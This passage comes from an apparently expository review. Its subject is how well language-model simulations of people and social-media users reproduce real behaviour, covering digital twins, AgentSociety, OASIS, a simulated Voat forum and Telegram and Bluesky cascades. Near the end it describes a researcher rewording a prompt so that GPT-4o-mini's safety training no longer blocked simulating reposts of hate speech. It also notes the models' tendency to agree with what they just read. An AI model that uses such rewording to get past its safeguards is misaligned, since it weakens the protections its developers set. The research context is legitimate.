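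Richer information did not improve these predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with interviews and 0.29 with the combined input. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives 0.28. The fine-tuned model did better, at 0.24, but only by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, much as a baseline that always predicts the most common choice would.

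Part of the explanation is that people's choices in the games were less consistent than their GSS answers. In a subset of 200 participants, people repeated their exact choice after two weeks only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for GSS answers. Their retest error was only 0.21, though, so their choices were still somewhat consistent. The interviews captured a little of this consistency. Within each game, the combined simulation's choices correlated at 0.11 with the participants', compared with 0.04 for demographics and 0.44 for the retest.

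The simulated players also too strongly favoured the choice that earns the most money, which is the hyper-rationality in the last row of the distortion table. Fine-tuning did not fix this either, because it made the model contribute too much.

No transcript stated how the person would play, and a model that searched the transcripts found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people understand themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Someone who sincerely describes herself as generous may still keep four of the five dollars. The researchers propose adding records of observed behaviour, such as what a person does on a computer all day. For social-media users, the equivalent is their past activity on the platform.

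### The digital-twin studies

Park and colleagues tested their simulations mostly on questions close to the material they had collected. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran an independent and harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin here is a language model given detailed information about one real person. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. GPT-4.1, given each person's earlier answers, acted as that person's twin in the same studies.

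| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts did not reliably improve accuracy by this measure. It did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. But a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do noticeably better. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

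The two teams also got different results on whether a simulation given rich information about a person answers more like that person or like a model given no information about them. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's. In a similar comparison by Park and colleagues on the GSS, the combined simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. A simulation given only demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the uninformed model 75% of the time.

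The different models may account for some of this, but the questions probably matter more. Peng and colleagues also trained decision trees on the same 500 answers, using up to 650 participants' real responses to each new question. Even these trees never reached a correlation of 0.29. The earlier answers evidently contained little information about the new questions, which limited how much a better language model could have improved the predictions. In the GSS study, by contrast, the model often had the person's views on a related subject. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting exercise habits. Similarly, a two-hour interview about someone's life, work and politics may reveal little about which video they repost.

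Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found a more favourable pattern in a survey of Europeans over 50. When agents had only demographic information, their answers clustered near the average, and they gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers to questions on financial knowledge. Giving each agent about 175 of the person's own answers reduced both problems but did not eliminate them. This study is less independent than Peng and colleagues' because two of its authors also worked on the GSS study.

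Three of Peng and colleagues' 19 studies dealt with social media or recommender systems, and the twins did badly in all of them. In one, the researchers prompted people to think about accuracy before asking which headlines they would share. The prompt did not reliably change participants' willingness to share false rather than true entertainment news. It made the twins clearly more discerning, as earlier published research would predict, and they may have been repeating findings about such prompts in the model's training data. A platform that tested the prompt on twins would have expected a benefit that these participants did not show.

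In another study, people chose which of several articles to share. They cared mostly about the headline and did not distinguish between more and less trustworthy sources. The twins took trustworthiness into account, gave the number of likes as much weight as the headline, and put far more weight on political lean than people did. In a simulated feed, users with these preferences would probably exaggerate the advantage of popular posts and the division between political camps. The third study asked about recommendation algorithms. The twins reported spending less time on platforms than people did, knew more about how the algorithms work, and were more likely to say that they changed their behaviour to influence future recommendations.

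Even the studies by Park, Peng and Garzón and their colleagues recorded only what people said they would share. No participant posted, liked or shared anything on a platform as part of the test. The two-hour interview includes a question about how participants use Facebook, Instagram and other social media, but the researchers did not compare the answers with any record of activity. A survey also requires an answer to every question, whereas a social-media user can scroll past a post and usually does. Participants also answered alone, without seeing others' answers. A simulator could therefore reach 72.8% on the GSS and still be wrong about whether someone reacts to a post at all.

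### Commercial use

Companies already sell simulated people as a replacement for market research. Simile, which Park founded with his co-authors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, The Next Web). The investors included CVS Health Ventures, which is also a major customer, according to a Chinese financial news report (中财网, 2026, *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元*). Another co-author of the GSS study, Robb Willer, owns shares in Simile. The insurer AXA, whose researchers led the European study, helped to fund the American one. Park and colleagues designed their study and collected the data before Simile existed, but they revised the study afterwards. The participants consented only to academic use of their interviews, so Simile has to build its products from other data,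 and the study's accuracy figures do not apply to those products.

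## AgentSociety: simulated polarization and inflammatory messages

Unlike the simulated people in the interview studies, agents in AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University in Beijing, can argue with each other and change their opinions. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, use it for five experiments, two of them about social media, and conclude that the outcomes align with real-world experimental results. They revised the paper in April 2026, and the journal *iFuture* accepted Piao and colleagues' article that July. For new projects, AgentSociety's documentation now recommends a newer version of the software, AgentSociety 2. (The platform also gave its name to the AgentSociety Challenge, a competition in predicting users' reviews.)

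### Agents with needs, in a simulated city

AgentSociety simulates an agent's whole day, while most simulations of social-media users cover only the time they spend scrolling. Each agent has a fixed profile (name, age, gender, education, personality) and a changing status covering its mood, money and relationships. The program ranks the agent's needs by urgency, following the psychologist Abraham Maslow, putting hunger before safety, which includes earning a living, and safety before company. The language model then plans actions to meet the most urgent need. An agent at work stops for lunch when it gets hungry, and in a free half-hour it may pick a friend to message.

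After each action, the model updates the agent's state of mind by rating six emotions (sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise) and the agent's support for a topic such as gun control, each from 0 to 10. The program stores events in one log and the agent's thoughts about them in another, and both influence later decisions.

Agents have family, friends and colleagues, and each tie has a strength from 0 to 100. They write more often to people they are close to, and more formally to colleagues. Pleasant exchanges strengthen a tie and unpleasant ones weaken it. Agents choose who receives each message, so AgentSociety resembles a messaging app more than a platform with a ranked feed. A program called the "supervisor" plays the role of the platform company. It checks messages before delivery, filters them by rules the researcher sets, and can block a user or the link between two users.

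The rest of the city runs on conventional simulation. Agents walk, drive or take buses and taxis through streets from real maps. Firms pay them wages, a government taxes them and banks pay interest. When an agent goes out, the language model chooses the kind of place, and a formula chooses which one:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{S_j / D_{ij}^{\beta}}{\sum_k S_k / D_{ik}^{\beta}}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that an agent goes from place $i$ to place $j$, $S_j$ is how attractive $j$ is, $D_{ij}$ is the distance, and $\beta$ sets how strongly distance deters the agent. If $\beta = 2$ and two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away, the agent goes to the nearer one 80% of the time.

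In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments*, the team (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how believable these agents were by asking 35 people to rate a simulated day out of 10. The average was 6.65 for plausibility and 7.28 for consistency, and both scores were lower when the agents had no needs. The agents' thoughts can still be odd. In the sample day printed in *AgentSociety*, an office worker looks at social networks after lunch and thinks, "Social capital accumulation facilitates opportunity discovery."

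### What the scale figures count

AgentSociety's headline figures are more than 10,000 agents and 5 million interactions. An average agent has about 492 interactions a day, but 466 of them are requests to the urban simulator for information such as the agent's own position, and only nine are messages to other agents. With 10,000 agents, that is about 91,000 messages a day, less than 2% of the 5 million interactions.

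Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) report the largest run in an engineering paper, *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*. They simulated 30,000 agents on 24 graphics processors. One round for all the agents took 252 seconds and covered 300 seconds of simulated time, so the simulation ran slightly faster than real time. To reach this speed, they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters.

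Zhang and colleagues also compared agents' movements with those of 169 Beijing residents. The simulation's error in predicting how widely people travel was 0.023 with the real map and 0.427 when the language model had to invent destinations and distances. The best conventional mobility model had an error of 0.024. Most of the accuracy on this measure therefore came from the map. The agents outperformed conventional models more clearly in predicting the sequence of purposes behind people's trips, with an error of 0.094 against 0.391.

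The two social-media experiments used hundreds of agents at most and measured opinions, emotions and the spread of messages, so we can infer little about them from AgentSociety's size or this comparison.

### The gun-control experiment

Piao and colleagues had 100 agents discuss gun control under three conditions. In the control group, supporters and opponents talked freely. Agents in the second group received only persuasive messages that agreed with them, and agents in the third received only persuasive messages from the other side. The table shows how opinions changed, with a dash where the paper gives no figure.

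| What agents heard | More polarized | More moderate | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 39% | 33% | – |
| Only their own side | 52% | – | – |
| Only the other side | 0% | 89% | 11% |

The zero follows from the other two figures in its row, which add up to 100%. Piao and colleagues take the second row as a sign of an echo chamber, in which contact with like-minded people makes opinions more extreme. They conclude from the third row that exposure to opposing views could be an effective way to curb polarization.

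The evidence for the echo chamber is weak. Even if each group had its own 100 agents, the 13-point difference between 39% and 52% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin is probably wider, because agents who talk to each other do not change their minds independently. The paper also reports no repeated runs.

It is also unclear whether people respond this way. During the 2020 US election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on Facebook that cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on how extreme their views were. This was a milder change than hearing only one side, so the two results could both be right, but the experiment does not support the simulated effect.

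The effect in the third row is too large to be chance. The problem is that every agent moved towards the other side, and none ignored the messages or became more committed to its original view.

### Opposing views on Twitter

Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tried something similar on real people. They offered money to Republicans and Democrats who regularly used Twitter to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposite side. Republicans became substantially more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the Democrats' change was too small to rule out chance.

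Bail and colleagues' experiment does not prove that the simulated result is wrong for one-to-one persuasion, because the two studies differ in ways that could matter. The human participants saw posts by public figures, written for a general audience, while the agents received messages meant to persuade them. A good argument from an acquaintance may well persuade someone whom a politician's tweet would only annoy. The experiment also measured views on a range of issues, not just gun control.

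The closest experiment on real users counts against the broader conclusion about exposure to opposing content. A platform that relied on the simulation might add posts from the other side to everyone's feed and expect nearly all users to become more moderate, but in the experiment Republicans moved in the opposite direction. Getting the direction wrong is a failure at the level of effects, and it is more serious than inflating an effect's size, which a researcher can correct by scaling the estimate down.

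The most likely cause is the tendency of chat models to agree with whatever they have just read. An agent that hears only the other side therefore concedes much more than one that hears only its own. The same tendency made Isabella, the party host in Smallville, take on other characters' interests.

### Thousands of agents and a different answer

An overlapping team got a different result from another simulation. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had thousands of agents, running mainly on ChatGPT, discuss gun control, abortion and support for the two US parties. These agents had no age, job or daily needs. Each started with a place in a random network and an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right, with 40% starting as neutral.

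In every round, the model writes reasons for an agent's opinion, chooses whom the agent talks to, and writes a message to persuade the recipient, who then updates its opinion. Over time, the share of neutral agents fell to 0.4% on gun control, 5.1% on abortion and 22.5% on the parties, and agents increasingly talked to others in their own camp. No prompt told them to prefer their own side, although the prompts had them try to persuade each other.

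At first the left-leaning camp was too large. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents who held the same opinion, so that neither had a reason to change sides. Right-leaning agents still sometimes moved left, but left-leaning agents never moved right. The drift therefore came from the model rather than social influence. One supposedly neutral agent declared strong support for the Democratic Party.

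The researchers then added a self-check, in which the model rewrites any message or opinion that contradicts the agent's current position. This reduced inconsistencies by 9% to 52%, and the two camps became roughly equal. Few studies in this field look for a bias in the model, isolate it and then correct it. But a rule that keeps agents consistent with their current opinions also makes those opinions harder to change, which may help preserve the camps.

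In this simulation, contact with opponents did not reliably make agents more moderate and sometimes made them more extreme, as in Bail and colleagues' experiment. The amount of contact may explain part of the difference from AgentSociety. Only 7% to 10% of an agent's interactions in this simulation were with opponents, whereas agents in AgentSociety's third group heard only from opponents. The self-check and the agents' lack of a background may also contribute to the difference.

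Two designs from overlapping teams lead to opposite recommendations for a platform considering the same intervention. Some human evidence supports each result, because people react differently to opposing views. In their follow-up paper on AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues sort human evidence into quantitative measurements, qualitative conclusions and unresolved debates. The distinction is useful, but agreement with one side of an unresolved debate is weak evidence for a simulator's accuracy, because the opposite result could have been supported in the same way.

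### Suspending accounts or cutting links

The second social-media experiment puts the supervisor to work. It draws on a real case from 2022, when a video of a woman chained in a hut near the Chinese city of Xuzhou caused public outrage. Piao and colleagues ran four versions:

- **Control:** a few agents start with ordinary messages about the case.
- **Inflammatory:** they start with emotionally charged, one-sided messages.
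- **Suspending accounts:** the messages are inflammatory, and the supervisor suspends any account that sends too many of them.
- **Cutting links:** the messages are inflammatory, and whenever one passes between two agents, the supervisor permanently removes their connection.

A language model classified messages as inflammatory or not. The researchers tracked how far the news spread and how strong the agents' emotions became over about 30 time steps.

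Inflammatory messages reached substantially more agents than ordinary ones and produced much stronger emotions. Both interventions reduced the spread and the emotion, and suspending accounts reduced both more. Piao and colleagues describe these differences in words and curves but give no effect sizes. They suggest that moderation aimed at users may work better than changing the structure of the network.

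Suspending accounts may work better than cutting links largely because of how networks work. If an account with 20 contacts keeps sending inflammatory messages, suspending it closes all 20 routes at once. Cutting links closes only one route for each message the supervisor catches, and that contact may still hear the story from another friend. A simple rule-based model would probably rank the two policies the same way. The ranking could also depend on how many offences lead to a suspension, because the supervisor cuts a link at the first offence. Piao and colleagues do not report results for other thresholds.

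They also leave out the harmless messages that each policy blocks and the users it punishes by mistake. A fair comparison has to count these, because suspending everybody would stop the spread completely. Real users can open new accounts, share screenshots or get angry about censorship, and these reactions could reverse the ranking of the policies.

The interviews with agents make this omission more serious. When asked why they had shared messages, agents cited sympathy, worry, a duty to inform others and a wish to make institutions respond. These motives are plausible, and people who have them may not stop quietly when a platform suspends them. In the real case, public pressure helped bring about an official investigation, so the lower emotional intensity that the experiment treats as a success is not obviously a good outcome. However, the interviews are not evidence of why real users shared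 messages, because the model can produce a sensible reason whether or not anyone had it.

### Direction, size and measured data

Piao and colleagues make a reasonable case for accepting an approximate match. Some real trials are too expensive for most researchers (they cite a basic income trial in Kenya that cost $30 million over 12 years), and researchers cannot choose when a hurricane happens. Experiments on people often give different numbers when repeated, so it would be unfair to demand exact numbers from a simulation. The follow-up paper also presents the agents as a way to pilot experiments and says that they cannot completely replace real ones. AgentSociety has an advantage over human trials because its surveys are not stored in an agent's memory, so asking a question does not change later behaviour.

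The comparisons are much weaker than the word "align" suggests. In the hurricane experiment, 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina, received weather updates. Their daily trips fell and recovered much as measured trips did during Hurricane Dorian in 2019, though the size and speed of the changes differed somewhat at the peak. In the basic-income experiment, agents who received $1,000 a month spent more and scored lower on a depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues compared these results only with the direction of published results from Texas.

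*AgentSociety* gives no measured human data to compare with its social-media experiments. It cites no human study for the gun-control results. For the inflammatory messages, it cites earlier research on how hashtags and emotional language spread on Twitter, which supports the direction of one result, that such messages spread further. It cites no human test comparing account suspension with cutting links, the comparison a platform would most want to rely on.

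A simulator can also easily match the direction of an effect by chance, since guessing between up and down is right half the time. Ranking several treatments in the right order, or predicting an effect that most people would not expect, is stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate. Bail and colleagues found an effect that most people would not expect, but AgentSociety's agents showed the opposite effect.

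### What the model may already have known

Most of the human findings that Piao and colleagues use for comparison were published before AgentSociety, so the models' training data may have included reports of them. An agent that stays at home in a hurricane may be reproducing what people do or what news reports say they do. The distinction matters little for a hurricane like earlier ones, but it matters a great deal for a new moderation rule, since there are no reports of how people respond to it.

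In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify the experiment they are in. They gave five models the instructions from 34 published simulations and asked what each simulation was studying. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. When Zhou and colleagues reran five published experiments under stricter conditions, the reported effects often vanished or reversed.

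A 2025 polarization study by Piao and colleagues, one of the 34, passed the recognition test, but Zhou and colleagues faulted it on three other criteria: lasting agent memory, prompts that avoid steering the agents, and the use of real human data as a reference. Passing the test also does not rule out the influence of training data, because a model that fails to name an experiment can still reproduce claims about echo chambers from its training data.

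Models can also predict results they have never read. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. That weakens the objection that a correct result must come from memory. But if a model can predict the direction of an effect from a description of the experiment, a simulation that gets only the direction right adds nothing beyond what a single prompt would provide. *AgentSociety* does not compare its simulation with a single prompt, though doing so would take very little effort.

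The opposing-contact result suggests that recall is not the whole explanation. Bail and colleagues' finding that people sometimes become more extreme after contact with opposing views is well known and was seven years old when *AgentSociety* appeared. It was probably in the models' training data, yet none of the agents became more extreme. A researcher who worries only about leaked answers would miss this kind of error, because it comes from how the model behaves in conversation.

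A cleaner test would use events from after the model's training. Researchers could record the agents' predicted trips before the next hurricane makes landfall, then compare them with the measured trips. For opinions, they could run the simulation and publish its predictions before a new human experiment, including how many people will not change their minds.

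## Reproducing the activity of real platforms: OASIS and a copied Voat forum

AgentSociety's social-media experiments had no measured human data for comparison. Other researchers have tested fidelity at the platform level by comparing simulated crowds with logs from real platforms. Two of the most detailed comparisons use OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit, and a copy of a technology forum on Voat, a now-closed site similar to Reddit.

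### How OASIS chooses posts and active users

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator for up to a million agents. At each step, a small language model, Llama 3 8B, picks the active agents' actions from a list of up to 21. One option is to do nothing, and the prompt includes the line "Most of the time, you just don't feel like reposting" to encourage this.

The simulated X feed mixes posts by followed accounts, ranked by likes, with posts by strangers. OASIS scores a stranger's post as

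$$\text{score} = \ln\!\left(\frac{271.8-a}{100}\right)\times\max\bigl(1,\ \log_{1000}(f+1)\bigr)\times\cos(E_p,E_u)$$

where $a$ is the post's age and $f$ is its author's number of followers. The cosine measures how close the post is in meaning to the reader's profile and recent posts. The age factor is 1 for a new post, 0.54 at age 100 and zero at about 172. The follower factor is 1 for anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers and 2 for someone with a million, so a celebrity's post can be half as relevant to the reader and still rank equally.

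The simulated Reddit ranks posts by net likes and age, with a formula close to the one Roytburg and Ippolito used. But OASIS multiplies the time term by the sign of the net vote, so a post with more dislikes than likes falls below all the others, however new it is.

Each step stands for three minutes. Every agent has a list of 24 probabilities, one for each hour of the day, which Yang and colleagues calculate from real posting histories:

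$$P_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\max_k f_{kj}}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is how often user $i$ posted in hour $j$, and the denominator is the same figure for the busiest user in that hour. If the busiest user posted ten times between 8 and 9 p.m. and another posted twice, OASIS activates the first at every step of that hour and the second at one step in five.

### 198 rumours on Twitter

A cascade is a post and all the reposts that descend from it. Yang and colleagues took 198 cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users, from two collections of Twitter rumours. They gave every agent the profile, follower links and activity pattern of a real user, released the original post and compared the next 150 minutes with what had happened on Twitter.

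OASIS compared simulated and real repost cascades on scale (how many users took part), depth (the longest chain of reposts) and maximum breadth (the most users at any one distance from the original post). If 50 people repost the original and three more people repost one of those reposts, the depth is 2 and the maximum breadth is 50. The average error was about 30% of the real cascade's final value. For a cascade with 200 participants, the simulated count would typically be off by about 60.

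Averaged over all the cascades, scale and breadth were not clearly too high or too low, but Yang and colleagues note that errors in opposite directions cancel in such an average. Depth was clearly too small. The agents reposted popular accounts directly but rarely passed a post along through less prominent users. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their simple recommender and sparse user profiles.

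The test was also easier than it looks, because every agent represented someone who had taken part in the real cascade. Many more people on Twitter presumably saw each rumour and scrolled past, but OASIS did not have to identify them, and no simulated cascade could involve more people than the real one. OASIS only had to predict how fast the participants would repost and by what routes. Even the timing came partly from the data, since the match became much worse when Yang and colleagues set every activity probability to 1. They did not run a simple rule-based model on the same cascades, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

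### One early dislike

People tend to like what others have already liked. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured this herd effect in 2013 by giving some comments on a website an initial like or dislike. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,600 agents and real comments from Reddit. Comments that started with a like ended with similar scores among agents and people, but those that started with a dislike ended much lower among agents than among people. People had tended to offset the dislike with likes, and Yang and colleagues conclude that humans "possess a stronger critical mind".

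The simulation's settings may explain some of the gap. At each step, about 360 agents were active and each read one post, while the program added 200 new posts. Each post was therefore read fewer than two times on average over the whole run, so a comment that started at −1 had little chance to recover, whatever the agents thought of it.

A second experiment used false statements, such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta", and did not compare the agents with people. With 100 agents, the initial vote made no visible difference to how strongly the replies disagreed. With 10,000 agents, posts that started with a dislike drew more disagreement. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that larger crowds behave differently. But they increased the number of posts along with the number of agents, and an active agent read five posts whatever the size of the crowd. The larger run also produced 1,393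 comments per step instead of 14, and a difference too small to detect in a few hundred comments can easily show up in 40,000.

The million-agent run simulated three hours and took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each of the 60 steps, so about 55% ($0.99^{60}$) never did anything. Agents wrote 733,824 posts in roughly 600,000 activations, more than one per activation, although most people who open X surely write nothing. Posts resembling four invented news stories outnumbered those resembling four official ones, but Yang and colleagues had no human data for comparison here either.

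### Thirty copies of a technology forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) simulated a smaller community, Voat's technology forum v/technology, and tested the simulation much more thoroughly. It used a platform called Y Social and compared 30 runs of the simulation with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum.

Tomašević and colleagues first calibrated the simulation, choosing settings that make its output fit known data. They used ten other 30-day samples, which averaged 576 users, 618 opening posts and 665 comments, to set how fast agents join and leave and how likely they are to post, comment or share a link. An active agent gets between one and ten actions, but only one about three-quarters of the time. For each action, the program draws two options, and the model picks one of them or does nothing.

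Much of the content in the simulated Voat forum came from the real one, because the agents shared links from a catalogue of 1,000 that Voat users had posted. Each agent had a few technology interests, a right-wing political leaning and a set tendency towards toxic language. The model was an uncensored version of Mistral with 24 billion parameters, chosen because ordinary chat models write too politely for a forum like Voat. The agents had no memory of earlier sessions.

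The table compares a typical 30 days. Its last column shows how far the settings determined each measure.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat | Set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Largely |
| Users | 610 | 591 | Largely |
| Active users per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Largely |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | Partly |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 | Partly |
| Toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 | Partly |
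| Toxicity of comments (0 to 1) | 0.161 | 0.189 | Partly |
| Opening posts by the top 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% | Partly |
| Core users, as a share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Connected pairs who interact repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% | No |
| Clustering (how often a user's contacts also interact) | 0.017 | 0.004 | No |

The simulated and real 99% confidence intervals overlap only for opening posts, users and daily active users. Overlap does not show that two numbers are equal. With 30 runs and 30 real periods, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the 14% excess in daily active users may well be real.

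In these networks, two users are connected if one replied to the other. Both networks had a core of well-connected users surrounded by occasional visitors. On Voat the core was about 22 people with many ties to everyone else, but in the simulation it was about 80 agents with looser ties. One would expect this from agents that cannot remember whom they interacted with the day before and never get more than ten actions at a time. The largest connected group was about the same size in both networks, with 406 members in the simulation and 414 on Voat, but only because two errors cancelled. The simulated network had more users (610 versus 486), and a smaller share of them belonged to that group (67% versus 85%).

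The simulation's average toxicity score was moderately too high, at 0.143 against 0.119 on Voat, but the error was much larger for opening posts. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were slightly too mild. Real users mostly opened with a link or a neutral remark and became hostile in the replies. A moderator who used the simulation to decide where to look for abuse would spend too much time on opening posts.

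Tomašević and colleagues found a Voat topic with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for 99.6% of the simulated topics, but that threshold is lenient. In the one run whose matches they list in full, a topic on medicine and genetics is paired with one on Silicon Valley layoffs (0.66), and a topic on conservative values with one on bitcoin (0.65). The test also checks only whether simulated topics have a match on Voat, not the reverse. A typical run had 24 topics and the Voat sample had 140, so the simulation could miss most of what people discussed on Voat without lowering the score.

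Individual posts and comments were less similar. On average, a simulated post scored 0.61 for similarity to its closest match among all the posts in the real forum, and a simulated comment scored 0.57. In a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, most pairs that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 shared some details but were not equivalent.

### Why matching an input proves little

The settings largely determine the activity figures here, as they do in simulators that give their agents a set activity level. A match between the simulated and real figures shows only that the researchers set the program up correctly and that the real forum changed little between the two sets of samples.

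A simple baseline that needs no simulation is to predict that the 30 comparison periods will look like the ten calibration samples.

| Measure | Calibration average | Simulation | Voat, comparison periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 618 | 593 | 569 |
| Users | 576 | 610 | 591 |
| Active users per day | 31.5 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 665 | 904 | 733 |

Copying the old averages predicts three of the four measures better than the simulation does. For comments, the copied average is 9% too low and the simulation is 23% too high. The simulation could still be useful, because an average cannot show what would happen under a different feed. But the activity figures are not a reason to trust the simulation's results for a different feed.

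Tomašević and colleagues also changed their settings one at a time in shorter runs. Spreading the actions more evenly among agents raised daily posts by 80%. Making the personas neutral cut average toxicity by 47% and left the number of comments almost unchanged. The simulation's toxicity therefore comes largely from the persona descriptions, as they acknowledge.

When researchers let the model decide how active agents are, their activity can differ greatly from that of real users. In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) let agents modelled on 100 Twitter users from the 2020 US election choose whether to post, reshare or stay inactive. The agents wrote about the same subjects as the real users, mainly Trump and Biden, but posted far fewer original tweets.

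### The same curve from different crowds

A simulation's output can match a real platform's for the wrong reasons, even when nobody set that output in advance. Suppose a forum of 100 people gets ten posts a day. Ten people could be posting daily while the rest only read, or everyone could be posting once every ten days. A chart of daily posts would look the same in both cases. Suspending the ten most active people would remove all the posts in the first case and a tenth of them in the second.

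The most active 1% of users wrote 30% of the opening posts on Voat but only 5% in its simulated copy, although the totals were close. Testing suspensions or posting limits on the simulated forum would therefore greatly underestimate how much the most active accounts matter.

In *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that nine patterns of opinion change covered about 80% of the 50 agents in a simulated debate. To make simulations cheaper, their program groups agents with similar opinions, network positions and incoming messages, makes one model call for the group and gives every member the result. This used 40% to 90% fewer tokens (the word fragments that determine the cost of a call) and largely preserved the overall course of the simulations. If copies can replace many of the agents with little change to the overall result, a good match to that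 result is weak evidence that the individual agents were accurate.

### Tests on Telegram and Bluesky

A sudden event is a harder test because past averages cannot predict it. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) simulated 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, with one agent per channel. They calibrated the simulation on March to May 2025 and tested it on June to August, which included the war between Israel and Iran. The first day of the war brought 10,201 messages about the conflict, almost five times as many as the busiest day in the calibration data.

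The simulated activity followed the real daily pattern with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for statistical baselines. This is better evidence than the Voat totals, though some of the timing came from news headlines that the program fed to the agents. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a reaction, and the simulated reaction to the war was too small. The channels wrote too much about the conflict overall, and their posts were forwarded too many times.

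*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compares LLM agents with simpler models on the same real networks, which *OASIS* did not do. It uses three hateful cascades and one harmless one from Bluesky, each with more than 2,000 reposts. The follower graph limited how far the simulated cascades could spread, whatever the agents decided. Even if everyone had reposted whatever the people they followed had posted, the hateful cascades would have reached only 8% to 24% of their real size, compared with 87% for the harmless one. Most people had probably found the hateful posts through recommendations, which the simulation left out.

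Huang therefore compared the cascades' shape and participants instead of their size. LLM agents with individual profiles matched the real shape more closely than hand-written rules did, with an average error of 0.73 compared with about 1.06. But one model with no individual profiles did better, at 0.57, and the rules were more accurate about how hostile the reposters were. The clear advantage of the agents with profiles was that they responded differently to hateful and harmless posts when the population stayed the same, which a rule that ignores the text cannot do.

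Huang had to change the prompt to get that far. When Huang asked the model (GPT-4o-mini) to play a user and decide whether to repost, its safety training interfered, and hateful posts reached at most 5% of users while the harmless one reached 92%. Asking the model instead to predict the probability that such a user would repost largely avoided the problem.

### A few LLM agents and a statistical model

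Running an LLM for every user is expensive, and it does not tell a platform which particular users will share a post. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation*, address both problems with a hybrid called HySID. It works in three steps:

1. The program picks a core of at most 1% of users, chosen for their activity or their closeness to the post's author.
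2. An LLM reads each core user's history and judges whether that person would engage with the post. Anyone with fewer than three recorded interactions counts as inactive.
3. A diffusion model, a neural network trained on past cascades, takes the likely sharers as a starting point and ranks everyone else.

Li and colleagues tested this on two Chinese platforms, Weibo and Zhihu, and on KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video viewing. Each method could select up to 100 users per post, and the table shows what share of the people who actually engaged were among those selected. The ranges cover four diffusion models.

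| Method | Weibo | Zhihu | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users at random | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentSociety (an LLM agent for every user) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Diffusion model alone | 4.5–21.5% | 0.4–3.8% | 4.1–6.4% |
| Hybrid | 25.4–27.0% | 3.5–4.8% | 5.8–8.1% |

AgentSociety did no better than random guessing at identifying who would share a post, even though its agents followed the general course of travel during a hurricane. The comparison is somewhat unfair because its agents answer only yes or no, so Li and colleagues had to take the first 100 who said yes, or all of them if there were fewer. All the LLM methods also ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B.

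Li and colleagues think the main reason is that most users have too little history for an LLM to reason from. An LLM judging one person at a time also misses patterns that a diffusion model learns from thousands of cascades, such as two people usually sharing the same things. Accuracy fell on Weibo and KuaiRand when they used the LLM for a core of 10% of users instead of 1%.

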